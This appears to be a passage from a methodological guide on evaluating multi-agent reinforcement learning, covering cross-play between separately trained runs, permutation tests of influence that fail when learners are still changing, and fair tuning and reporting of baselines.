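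A large loss when agents from different runs are paired doesn't mean that the original runs missed an equilibrium. In the coordination game that pays 10 for a match, half the runs settle on action 0 and half on action 1. Every run is at a perfect equilibrium, but agents from different runs match only half the time, so their average payoff falls by 50%.

In two-player zero-sum games, unlike in games generally, any equilibrium strategy for Row and any equilibrium strategy for Column form an equilibrium with the same expected payoffs. If Row's payoff changes by more than chance would explain when it plays a Column from another run, at least one of the runs was not at an equilibrium. The test should use one player's payoff, since the two payoffs always sum to zero. It can't detect a mistake common to all runs, such as every player always showing heads.

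Strong regularisation can remove the loss without improving play. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in cooperative games, a large enough entropy bonus leads policy gradient learners to the same policies from any starting point. In the coordination game, those policies are the even split, which earns 5 with both partners and strangers.

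Eight runs give 28 pairs of different runs but only eight independent results. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore use each run in just one pairing with another run when they calculate margins of error. They also tested whether changing the code matters more than changing the seed. It didn't in their cooperative card game, where agents scored 4.89 with partners from another run of the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners trained by a different version. They had excluded half of the 22 versions because those agents played badly even with the partners they had trained with.

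### Trends that look like influence

Players randomise independently at a mixed equilibrium of a one-round game, so one possible test is whether one player's past actions help to predict the other's next action. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this test can go badly wrong while agents are still learning.

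Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's last action improves a prediction of the other's next action, beyond what the other's own last action provides. The standard permutation test checks whether a value is large by shuffling the first agent's actions 200 times and recalculating it each time. This test was applied to pairs of Q-learners from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. A sound test should flag about 5% of such pairs.

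| Method | Public goods game | Congestion game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole run | 100% | 99.95% |
| Drop the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within short blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Fading exploration causes this false correlation. Suppose two unconnected agents each play action 1 half the time in the first half of a run and 1% of the time in the second. Each plays it 25.5% of the time overall, so independent agents with that constant rate would both play it in about 6.5% of rounds. The actual share is 12.5%, because both play it mostly in the early rounds. Shuffling one agent's actions across the whole run removes their trend, which makes the original data look correlated by comparison, while shuffling within short blocks keeps the trend.

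Dropping the early rounds doesn't help if the agents are still changing later. After those rounds were dropped, 95.7% of the action series in the public goods game passed tests of stationarity, but only 56.8% did in the congestion game. With four learners in the public goods game, 43.7% passed, and every remedy flagged too many pairs. Shuffling within blocks, for example, flagged 9.8%. Checking for trends is therefore necessary even after exploration has reached its final level.

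### A fair baseline

These tests can also show whether a new method beats independent learning, if both get the same amount of tuning. Suppose 50 settings of a method are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The best of the 50 will still look about 2.2 standard deviations better than average. A baseline tried with only one setting would lose to it even if the two methods were equally good. This is one way under-tuned baselines have misled the field.

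Uneven tuning can also favor the baseline. Naboulsi tuned the learning rate for PPO but used recommended settings, adapted to a short training budget, for NFSP and a neural version of CFR. PPO's averaged policies reached an exploitability of 0.016, against 0.496 for NFSP and 0.122 for neural CFR. Naboulsi discloses this difference in tuning, so readers can allow for it. The study also includes exact CFR, which shows how far PPO's result was from the best available. Exact CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0037 in 69 seconds, while PPO took about 300 seconds.

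Researchers should also report the entropy coefficient and any schedule for reducing it. The work on high entropy regularisation found that the coefficient greatly affects how well independent PPO agents play with partners they did not train with, and it recommends testing far higher values than usual. It also found that making the policies greedy after training often recovers the reward lost to randomness. Researchers should report this step too, because in a game like matching pennies it would turn a nearly optimal policy that picks one action 50.1% of the time into a fully exploitable one that always picks that action.

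Finally, a baseline needs enough runs to show all the outcomes it can reach. If a method reaches each of two equilibria half the time, the chance that every run reaches the same one is 25% with three runs, about 6% with five, and below 1% with eight. The results should be shown separately for each run. In the coordination game, averaging over many runs would show each agent playing action 0 about half the time, which looks like the mixed equilibrium even though every run ended on a pure one.
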